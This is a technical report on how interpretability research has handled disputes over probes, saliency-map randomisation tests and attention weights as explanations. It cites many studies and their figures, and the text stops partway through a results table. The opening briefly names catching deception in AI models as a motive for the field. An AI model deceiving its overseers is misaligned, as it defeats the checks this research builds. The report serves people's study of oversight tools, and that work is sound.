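# How interpretability research has settled its own methodological disputes

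## What an interpretability method claims, and how the claim can be wrong

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, the systems behind chatbots, image recognition and most other current AI. An explanation method takes a network and returns a statement about why or how it produces its outputs, such as that an image classifier relied on a dog's ears, or that a few components in a language model track who is speaking. Many researchers hope to use such statements to catch deception and other faults that ordinary testing would miss. Since 2018, however, critics have argued that several of the main methods produce explanations that look convincing but are wrong.

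Eight such disputes stand out. They concern saliency maps (heat maps laid over images), the attention weights of language models, probes (small classifiers trained on a network's internal states), activation patching (experiments that swap one internal state for another), circuits (maps of cooperating components), sparse autoencoders (large dictionaries of internal directions, the subject of two disputes), and language models that describe another model's internal states in words.

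### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. It runs in stages called layers, each of which multiplies and adds the previous layer's numbers. Training sets the multipliers, called weights, by adjusting them a little at a time to improve the outputs. After training, the weights stay the same for every input. An activation is the list of numbers a layer computes for a given input, so it changes with the input. Researchers call a single entry in that list a neuron.

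Today's language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each one. This running list is the residual stream, which *Tracr* (2023), a paper on building transparent test networks, describes as a kind of memory that earlier layers use to pass information to later ones. Two sorts of component add to it. Attention heads move information between tokens: for each token, a head computes a set of proportions over the tokens in the text, the attention weights, and brings in a mixture of their information in those proportions. MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) work on each token separately and transform what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next as

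h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ and h′(ℓ) is the stream once attention has added its share. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Since every component only adds, the stream at any depth equals the original token numbers plus everything that the components have contributed so far. Researchers can therefore ask what one head contributed, take that contribution out, and let the rest of the calculation run.

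Reading neurons one by one reveals little. The usual reason, given in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), is that the model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread across many of them. Researchers look for directions instead. A direction v is a fixed set of multipliers, one per neuron, and the weighted sum h·v measures how far an activation h points in that direction. If the sum is high for cheerful text and low for gloomy text, v is a candidate for "the sentiment direction".

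### Present, used and convincing

A very small network can sort film reviews into positive and negative. It looks up a list of numbers for each word, averages the lists into one activation h, and computes a weighted sum w·h. If the sum is above zero, the network labels the review positive.

An average of word vectors like h can also reveal how long the text was, even though averaging would seem to discard that information. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) tested such averages on Wikipedia sentences. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations, to sort the averages into eight bands of sentence length. It was right 45% to 65% of the time, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common band. This worked mostly because word vectors point in many directions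 and cancel more as more of them are averaged, so longer sentences yield averages closer to zero. When Adi and colleagues replaced every word with a random one, the probe's accuracy fell only slightly.

So the activations contain the length, and a probe would find it, but this toy network's label does not depend on it. Shrinking h towards zero brings w·h closer to zero but never changes its sign, so the trace of length in the size of h cannot change the label.

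Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, pointed out that a probe is trained separately from the network it examines, and that early work had mostly assumed the network uses what the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed why that assumption is unsafe. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could never help with the task. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences with roughly 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and it did about as well on networks whose training data mixed the tenses. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophy paper, describes a useful intermediate case, in which information is in a form that the system *could* exploit. A successful simple probe is fair evidence of that, but not evidence that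 the system actually exploits the information.

To show that a model uses a representation, researchers have to intervene on it. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a sentiment direction v in small language models. They removed it by replacing the activation h with h − (h·v)v, which sets the component along v to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. On a standard set of film-review sentences, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. In a related test, they replaced the component along v with the one from a review of the opposite sentiment. This flipped the model's answer 53.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a random direction.

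In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) ran the removal test on newer models, with a direction found by a different method. Accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B. Removing random directions of the same size lowered it by at most 0.88 points on average. If chance is 50%, the models lost about 15%, 46% and 99% of their above-chance accuracy. Whether a network uses a direction is therefore a matter of degree. All three models use this one, but without it Llama keeps most of its above-chance accuracy and Qwen3-8B keeps almost none.

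A third claim, that the account makes sense to the person reading it, often implicitly accompanies these two. A reader would probably accept an explanation of a hostile review that highlighted "horrible" and "hated". Yet in the experiment by Tigges and colleagues, nearly half of the lost accuracy came from removing the sentiment direction at commas alone, where the model had collected the sentiment of the preceding words. Highlighted commas would look like a bug to most readers, but they would show where the model held the sentiment more accurately than highlighting only the adjectives.

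Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out the vocabulary that much of the field now uses. An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a person, and faithful if it matches what the network computes. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is mistaken. People using it would make better decisions, because the more plausible explanations accompany the right answers, but every explanation would be false. User satisfaction and even user performance therefore cannot establish faithfulness. Their more worrying case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful reason for it.

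They also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. The practical question is whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. This matters for the disputes because a single counterexample can refute the claim that a method is faithful without showing how often the method goes wrong.

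### Marking without an answer key

Researchers can inspect every number inside a network, but they have no list of correct explanations to test interpretability methods against. Human judges cannot supply one because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers instead use proxies, which are measurable quantities that should be high when an explanation is faithful. These proxies rest on different assumptions and do not always agree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about measuring faithfulness, still calls the matter an open validation problem.

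Even a well-established proxy can rank candidate explanations wrongly. A circuit is a subset of a network's components said to carry out a particular behaviour. Researchers usually score a circuit by replacing the activations everywhere outside it and measuring how much the output changes, but the replacement also changes the surroundings in which the circuit operates. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of circuits produced by automatic search methods. A standard faithfulness score rated the circuit with the worse behaviour higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. The score is good enough for discarding bad candidates, but it is a poor basis for declaring that one of two close rivals is the real mechanism.

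In other disputes the measurement is sound but doesn't support the claim made from it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, for instance when researchers treat a probe's ability to read a concept as evidence that the network computes it. This mistake is easier to make when the question is vague, and a fair share of the field's disputes have been about what the original claim was. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives "Is this the honesty feature?" as an example of a question with no stated target, and warns that without a precise target even good metrics may validate structure no more meaningful than a random baseline.

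An interpretability illusion is an explanation that passes the usual checks but does not reflect the network's computation. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that relying on intuition had already produced some illusory progress. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (May 2026) rated four families of methods on whether their claims can be refuted, whether their results can be reproduced, and whether they predict what a model will do. None passed all three tests, and attention-based explanation failed every one. The ratings are coarse (yes, no or maybe), but they suggest that newer methods still have the problem.

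### Four kinds of check

A check is useful only if the explanation could fail it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies this condition to the field's newest tools. Four kinds of check come up repeatedly.

One check is to run the method where there should be little or nothing to find. In a randomised control, researchers apply the same method to a network, label set or component that they have made random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment in which 300 sentences from film reviews were fed to BERT, an early transformer, with random, untrained weights. Both a search for correlations and a simple probe turned up apparent traces of sentiment. A routine correction for running many tests at once would remove the correlations. Results are harder to interpret when they are well above chance but no better than those from a random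 network. Random weights scramble the input without destroying it, so a probe can find real information about the text in a network that has learned nothing. The useful measure is therefore how far the trained network's result exceeds the random network's.

A baseline is a simpler method given the same task, which the new method has to beat. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low, which nobody can say without a comparison. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines among the field's current failings. With language models, the baseline is often just to ask the model. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability methods, guards against crediting an internal analysis with information that a plain prompt would have obtained. An explanation can still be true if the method loses to a baseline, but the method becomes harder to justify, and some disputes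 are much more about usefulness than truth.

Interventions, such as removing the sentiment direction, test whether the network uses what a method has found. Barez and colleagues distinguish necessity from sufficiency. If M is the network's performance on some behaviour, the necessity of a set of components is 1 − M(without them)/M(whole network), and their sufficiency is M(with only them working)/M(whole network). Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each score with that of a random set of components of the same size. Interventions provide stronger evidence than probes, but they too can mislead. Removing a part may change nothing because other parts compensate. Two interventions on the same direction can also give conflicting results. Radwan could not steer Qwen models by adding the sentiment direction to their activations, although removing it had severely impaired Qwen3-8B.

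The remaining option is to test explanation methods on networks whose mechanism is already known. *Tracr* translates a short, human-written program directly into the weights of a transformer. *InterpBench* (2024) objects that such networks look little like ordinary trained ones, so a method tuned on them may work poorly elsewhere. It instead trains transformers to follow a known circuit while keeping their weights and activations close to those of natural models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists both approaches as ways to build benchmarks. *Pando* uses models that have learned a known decision tree, and also controls whether each model has learned to explain itself truthfully, falsely or not at all. If a method fails on networks like these, its defenders need to explain why. Success is weaker evidence, because ordinary training may produce much messier mechanisms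 than researchers would think to build.

### Verdicts and the clock

This report classes each dispute as settled, narrowed or open. A dispute is settled when both sides accept that the original claim was right, that it was wrong, or that it holds under stated conditions. It is narrowed when the original claim survives in a weaker form, for example when "the network relies on this information" becomes "this probe shows that the information is present". A dispute is open when it has been neither settled nor narrowed.

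A dispute runs from the first published challenge until later work from both sides takes the answer for granted. Papers often circulate for a year or more before a journal or conference publishes them, so the date that counts is that of the first public version. The sign that a dispute has ended is that papers mention the answer only in passing. *What do your logits know?* (2026), for example, briefly notes that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it, and calls the distinction "well-established".

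Dating the start and end of a dispute takes judgement. Doubts tend to appear in footnotes and closing paragraphs before anyone writes a paper about them, and a remark that one author makes in passing may be taken by another as a challenge. The same researcher can also appear on both sides. Belinkov co-wrote the 2016 sentence-length study, which presented probes as fairly trustworthy, and the 2020 tense experiment, which did not. A dispute may also fade without being resolved, because researchers drop the method or move on to a newer one. It still counts as open, so it has no end date.

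## Saliency maps and the randomisation tests

The first of the eight disputes is about saliency maps, which are supposed to show the pixels that mattered to a network's classification of an image. In 2018 two research groups reported that some of the best-looking maps barely depended on what the network had learned.

### How to make a saliency map

An image classifier computes a score for each class, such as "tabby cat", and outputs the class with the highest score. Let S be the score for one class and x the image. The simplest saliency map is the gradient ∂S/∂x, which measures how much slightly brightening each pixel would change S. For a network with only two input pixels that computes S = 3x₁ − x₂, the map is (3, −1). Brightening the first pixel raises the score, and brightening the second lowers it by a third as much. In a real network, a pixel's effect passes through many layers, so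 the software works backwards from the score to the pixels, multiplying the effects layer by layer. Training uses the same procedure, called backpropagation, to work out which weights to adjust.

Gradient maps of photographs usually look noisy. Guided backpropagation produces cleaner maps by changing how gradients pass back through ReLUs. Most image networks use these functions, which keep positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Ordinary backpropagation passes a gradient back through a ReLU only where the ReLU's input was positive. Guided backpropagation also sets every negative gradient to zero at that point, which often produces a crisp outline of the object.

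Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer, which still records roughly where things are in the image. It weights each of that layer's feature maps by its average gradient, adds them up and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse blob. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the blob by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline image x̄, typically all black, and averages the gradient along the straight path from x̄ to x:

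IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

The values in this map add up to S(x) − S(x̄), the image's score minus the baseline's. A simpler related method, gradient × input, multiplies the gradient by the image.

### Two tests with random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two randomised controls. Both assume that if a map stays the same when the network changes completely, it cannot explain what the network learned.

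In the first test, the researchers took a trained network and made a saliency map for an image. They replaced the weights of the top layer, nearest the output, with random numbers and made the map again. Then they randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no learned weights remained. For Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs, this took 17 steps. They also randomised each layer on its own, leaving the rest intact.

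For the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it correctly predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise its training labels, and it does no better than guessing on new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The smaller networks in the study classified handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

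Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps in several ways. Rank correlation measures how well the maps agree on the order of pixels by importance, and they computed it with both signed and absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch and better reflects how similar they look. To calibrate the measures, they compared maps of 50 ImageNet images with pure noise, and both rank correlation and SSIM averaged less than 0.001 in magnitude.

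Gradients and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed when the researchers randomised the top layers. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed however much of the network the researchers randomised. Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. When the attribution values kept their signs, the maps' rank correlation with the originals fell to zero almost immediately. But the bird in the test photograph was still visible in the maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had become random, and SSIM and the rank correlation of absolute values also indicated that the maps were still similar to the originals. In the label test, guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as positive evidence, although the network had learned only shuffled labels.

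Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. The guided backpropagation maps looked very similar to the filter's output. This makes them easy to over-trust, because someone who sees the outline of a bird next to the label "bird" will tend to take the outline as the reason for the label. They also applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates a child's age from a skeletal X-ray. The maps from the trained network and from one with entirely random weights were virtually indistinguishable.

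The machine-learning conference NIPS accepted the work in 2018 and made its reviews public. They were favourable overall but not unanimous. One reviewer gave it a 7 and would not have argued "too strongly against rejection", another placed it marginally below acceptance, and a third raised their rating to 8 after the authors replied. The first reviewer wrote that the tests could identify bad explanations but could not really identify good ones, and asked what people should conclude from the maps. The third doubted the label test, because the features that help a network memorise an image may be the same ones that help classify it. This reviewer also thought edges were a reasonable explanation of the one-layer network the researchers had analysed, since such a network does little more than detect edges.

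### Why some maps ignore the network

Five months before the tests appeared, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) had explained guided backpropagation's behaviour in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showing that the method largely redraws the input.

They began with a small network whose weights are all random. Its first layer compares each patch of the image with many random filters, and the ReLU zeroes the output of filters that point away from the patch. The remaining filters point roughly towards it, so their average resembles the patch. An ordinary gradient adds these filters with random positive and negative weights, so they cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation drops the filters with negative weights, so the sum still resembles the patch. Across all the patches, the map is approximately the original image, whichever class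 it is supposed to explain. For colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels, about a thousand filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1.

After training, filters in the network's first layer respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges drop out of the map and a line drawing remains. The choice of class still has little influence. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16, a widely used image network, classified it as a busby (a tall fur hat). The gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

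Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that the problem was much wider. They tested eight methods that modify backpropagation, and only one of them, DeepLIFT, passed. Among the failures were the common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the class score and shares it out among the neurons of the layer below according to their contributions, repeating this until it reaches the pixels. One popular version counts only positive contributions. Each step backwards then amounts to multiplying by a matrix with no negative entries, and long products of such matrices lose information. A small example shows how:

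A = [2 1; 1 2], A² = [5 4; 4 5], A³ = [14 13; 13 14]

(The semicolon separates the rows.) The two columns of A are 37 degrees apart, those of A² are 13 degrees apart, and those of A³ are about 4 degrees apart. After enough layers all the columns point the same way, and the product has the form C = cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed lists of numbers. For any starting vector v, Cv = c(γᵀv), which is c times a single number. The chosen class enters the calculation through v, so "cat" and "dog" produce the same map at different strengths, and rescaling the map for display removes that difference.

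Sixt and colleagues confirmed this on two standard networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Maps for the correct class and for a random class had an SSIM very close to 1 for the methods with this problem, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. They suggested that few people had noticed because it is easy to blame the network when an explanation looks odd, and because most images in the standard datasets contain one object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. The problem may not matter much in some applications. Other researchers had used LRP to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where Sixt and colleagues thought local, low-level features might be enough.

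The same paper corrected the 2018 result. Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were randomised. The first NIPS reviewer had asked whether the implementation was correct. Guided backpropagation therefore depends on the network's early layers but not on the later ones, which make the decision. The bug may also have affected the X-ray comparison, since Nie and colleagues had found visible differences between trained and fully random networks. The finding about the later layers still holds, because it was reproduced in independent code and has a mathematical explanation.

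### The case against the tests

Integrated gradients had the strongest case for disputing its test result. Two of its inventors, Sundararajan and Taly, replied in June 2018 to an earlier, shorter paper by Adebayo and colleagues. According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), they argued that the method passes if the comparison keeps the signs of the map. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, traced the bird that persisted in the maps to the factor (x − x̄) in the formula. With a black baseline, this factor is just the photograph, so it stays the same whatever the weights. When they left it out, the maps looked random from the third randomised layer on, and SSIM fell to roughly half. They also ran the test on a BERT model that classified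 the sentiment of film reviews. Its maps changed under randomisation with or without the factor, because a list of word-vector entries has no visible shape to carry over.

This mostly rebuts the concern that integrated gradients doesn't depend on the network. It doesn't help someone looking at the usual map of a photograph, because they still see the bird in both cases.

A more general objection came from Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. An MNIST image contains a digit and nothing else. A random network may well respond to the digit, and highlighting it would then be the right answer for both networks. In that case similar maps are a product of the task, and the method is not at fault. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher tests. Yona and Greenfeld therefore averaged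 over tasks. If E(x; M) is the map for image x and network M, the effect of training is

Σₜ [E(x; Mₜ) − E(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

where Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random one, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. The original test used only natural tasks.

They then built tasks for which the right map was known. In one, each image put two photographs together, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso on the trained network and both photographs on a random network. It passed by this standard, as did the plain gradient.

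Yona and Greenfeld explicitly kept the principle that a map must depend on the network, but concluded that the test, done carefully, may be too weak to choose between methods. Their evidence is mainly example images, and it is compatible with the earlier theory. Nie and colleagues had already found that trained early filters determine which patches reach the map, so a network trained to ignore baboons could easily filter them out. The experiment did not compare one network's maps for two different classes, the comparison on which guided backpropagation does worst.

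Binder and colleagues had more at stake, since several of them had introduced LRP in 2015. They started from a conflict between the randomisation test and the occlusion test, in which researchers cover the regions that a map ranks highest with blurred patches and record how fast the class score drops. In occlusion tests on 1,000 ImageNet images, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did clearly better than gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients. The randomisation test ranks the methods in nearly the opposite order.

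They blamed the test, for two reasons. The first is the similarity measure. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If a map is pure noise, the covariance averages out to zero and so does almost all of the score. A method could therefore get the best possible result by drawing static. Gradient maps are noisy, so part of their success may have nothing to do with sensitivity to the network.

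The second reason is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, no upper layer can use the lake, and a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. If one of two equally large groups of neurons is at least ten times as active as the other, a theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that the less active group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer inside ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were strongly correlated, so the maps should have stayed similar.

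These are good arguments against ranking methods by how much their maps change, but they do less to restore confidence in guided backpropagation. Binder and colleagues acknowledged that occlusion is an imperfect check because it produces unnatural images, and a map that only outlines the single object in a photograph would probably do well on it. Sixt and colleagues also cite an experiment that retrained the network after removing the highlighted pixels, which avoids testing it on images unlike its training data. In that experiment, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did equally badly, and both did worse than random.

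Binder and colleagues did not dispute that changing a network's parameters should change its explanations, but they asked researchers to use the test only as a yes-or-no check. The first NIPS reviewer had said much the same four years earlier, and Adebayo and colleagues had called their own work a stepping stone "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Binder and colleagues also softened their wording. Their preprint called the test "often overestimated", while the abstract of *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, as published at CVPR in 2023, warned that it "can be overinterpreted".

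Two of Binder's co-authors then helped to repair the randomisation test. *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two variants to address the noise problem. One averages over many noisy samples, so that a method gains less from producing noise. The other drops the similarity measure and checks whether the map becomes more complex once all the weights are random. It compares only the trained and the fully random network, so it also avoids the half-randomised networks that Binder and colleagues had criticised. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) developed these variants further.

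### What a passing map can tell its reader

Passing the test shows that a map depends on the network, but not that it helps anyone find a fault. Adebayo and other colleagues studied whether maps help with this in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). The maps could reveal that a network relied on image backgrounds, but the people in the study mostly failed to identify defective networks from them and used the networks' predictions instead. In a 2022 follow-up, the researchers planted misleading clues in training data. The maps were ineffective when the user did not know what clue to look for, especially if it was diffuse, like a blurred background. Some maps also suggested that a network relied on a clue when it did not.

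Theory gives a reason to expect problems with some of these methods. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues studied methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output on the input being explained and its output on the baseline. It is linear if, for a model that is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the value for a feature depends only on that feature's own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, have both properties.

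A one-feature example shows the difficulty. Take the baseline 0, the input 1, and two models, f(x) = x and g(x) = 5x − 4x². Both models equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces any such method to give the feature the value 1 in both cases. But at x = 1 the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −3. A small increase in the input therefore raises the output of f and lowers the output of g, although the explanation is the same for both. More generally, the theorem shows that for moderately rich classes of model, and without strong extra assumptions about the data or the training, nobody can conclude that a user of these methods does better than random guessing at predicting how the output would change or at spotting reliance on a spurious feature.

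The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which is not complete and correctly reports both slopes. But the gradient is close to zero where a score has levelled off, even for pixels that were essential in getting the score that high. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, treats such failures as cases of using a method to answer a question it was not designed for, which seems right. A slope and a share of the total are both legitimate quantities, but "which pixels mattered?" could refer to either.

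When input features carry nearly the same information, as neighbouring pixels often do, equally accurate models may rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, in this case, no ranking of all the features can be both faithful to each model and stable across the models. A saliency map can still be right about one network, but retraining that network may change the ranking.

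### Verdict: narrowed, May 2018 to November 2022

Researchers originally claimed that saliency maps show which parts of an image produced a network's decision. They now make the weaker claim that some maps depend on the network, and that each kind measures a particular mathematical property of it. Reaching this point took four and a half years, from Nie and colleagues in May 2018 to Binder and colleagues in November 2022. Binder and colleagues defended the criticised methods, but accepted that explanations must respond to the network's parameters and limited the randomisation test to a pass or a fail. The relative merits of the methods that pass are still open, and so is the practical value of guided backpropagation for finding objects.

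Later work treats the test as routine. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduced an image classifier with built-in maps, applied the layer-by-layer randomisation to them, and reported that they changed substantially. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists guided backpropagation as the standard example of a method that fails the test. Researchers have since applied the same control to sparse autoencoders.

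The methods that failed have not disappeared. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) describes a recent "proliferation" of methods that modify backpropagation, and notes that their clear pictures still encourage the belief that they reveal how a model decides. It proposes reading the maps as the input information that the network used instead of as a score for each pixel, which would be a more modest claim.

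## Attention weights as explanations

A language model computes attention weights in the course of making a prediction, whereas researchers have to compute a saliency map afterward. For several years, many researchers therefore treated attention weights as a ready-made explanation. The dispute began in February 2019, when Jain and Wallace reported in *Attention is not Explanation* that very different weights often led to the same prediction.

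### One weight per word

Most of the models in the dispute were recurrent networks, the standard tool for text before transformers. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a running summary as it goes. The usual choice was a bidirectional LSTM (short for long short-term memory), which reads the text forwards and backwards and gives each word t a list of numbers h_t that combines the two summaries. The attention step scores each list and converts the scores into weights:

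e_t = vᵀ tanh(W₁h_t + W₂q)

α_t = exp(e_t) / Σₛ exp(e_s)

The values of v, W₁ and W₂ are learned in training. The query q is what the words should be relevant to, such as the question in a question-answering task. A classifier that reads a single text can omit it. The second line, a softmax, makes the weights positive and add up to 1. The network then computes the weighted average c = Σ α_t h_t, and its last layer turns c into a prediction. Transformers use the same softmax but compute the scores by multiplying queries by keys. Jain and Wallace got broadly similar results with this variant.

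These weights are easy to read as importance scores because there is one per word, they are shares of a total, and the model already computes them. Attention had also entered the field through machine translation, where the weights often matched each translated word with its source. Jain and Wallace quoted a 2016 paper that called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models", and admitted that one of them had also presented attention as interpretable. Other researchers had used the weights on words like "she" to check whether a job classifier relied on gender.

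The difficulty is that α_t multiplies h_t rather than word t, and in a recurrent network h_t can contain information from anywhere in the text.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested both on classifying film reviews, news articles, tweets about drug side effects, and hospital discharge notes, on answering questions, and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

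Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in output when the word is left out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the tasks. On full-length film reviews it was 0.37, meaning the two rankings put roughly 68% of word pairs in the same order, where chance is 50%. Agreement with the leave-one-out measure was similarly low, from 0.05 to 0.44. Jain and Wallace then replaced the LSTM with a simple layer that processes each word on its own. Agreement with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84, so most of the disagreement seemed to come from the LSTM mixing information between words before the attention step.

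To test the other expectation, they kept every h_t fixed and changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, they found weights close to the maximum possible distance from the originals. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", but the model made the same confident prediction. The main exception was the diagnosis of diabetes from discharge notes. When a note contained one of the few words that clearly indicate the disease, moving attention away from that word changed the answer.

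The last layer's score is a weighted average of the scores it would give to each h_t alone. For example, if a recurrent network has spread the "negative" signal across three words, those scores might be −4.0, −4.2 and −3.9, and any set of weights gives a final score between −4.2 and −3.9. If the signal stays in a single word, the scores might be −12, 0 and 0, and the final score can fall anywhere from −12 to 0 depending on the weights.

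In June, Serrano and Smith (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Is Attention Interpretable?* by removing parts of the input to the attention layer. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. They did the same with a randomly chosen weight. In recurrent models that attend to whole sentences, neither removal changed the decision for 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset. When only one removal changed the decision, it was usually that of the highest weight, so the weights were not meaningless.

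Serrano and Smith then removed items from the top of a ranking downwards until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In each of the 16 models that mixed context into each word, ranking by gradient beat ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it lost. In models with no such mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. Their test was less demanding than Jain and Wallace's, since they checked only whether the weights identify the important h_t, not the important words. Attention often failed even this test, although they still described it as a noisy predictor of importance.

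### The reply and its four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in August with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the comparison with gradients convincing and concentrated on the substitute weights. They argued that it was unsurprising for other weights to give the same result, since the model outputs one number and the film reviews average 179 words. For a review of that length, the weights only have to add up to 1 and produce the right score. These two equations leave 177 of the 179 weights free to vary, as long as none is negative. Wiegreffe and Pinter also denied that an explanation has to be the only one, and said attention could provide "an explanation, not *the* explanation".

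Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using the LSTM and six of the original datasets. The simplest was a baseline that gives every word the same weight. On two sets of news articles, it did almost as well as learned attention, with F1 scores of 0.960 and 0.964 respectively on one of them. F1 combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, and a perfect score is 1. If a network does not need attention for a task, we can learn little about attention in general from its weights on that task, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both news datasets.

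They trained eight copies of the model from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights were fairly stable on single sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset). They varied widely between copies for patients without diabetes, which makes the substitute weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less remarkable.

The remaining tests were more ambitious. In one, they trained a simple network that processes each word without context, and imposed fixed weights on it from outside. If an LSTM's attention picks out informative words, it should help this network too. In the other, they trained an adversary, a complete LSTM that learns to copy the original model's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. Its training loss was

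TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where TVD measures the difference between the two models' predictions, KL measures the difference between their weights, and λ sets how much the second counts. The results for the four remaining datasets, as F1 scores, were:

| Model | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
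| LSTM with equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network with equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network with its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network with the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network with the adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

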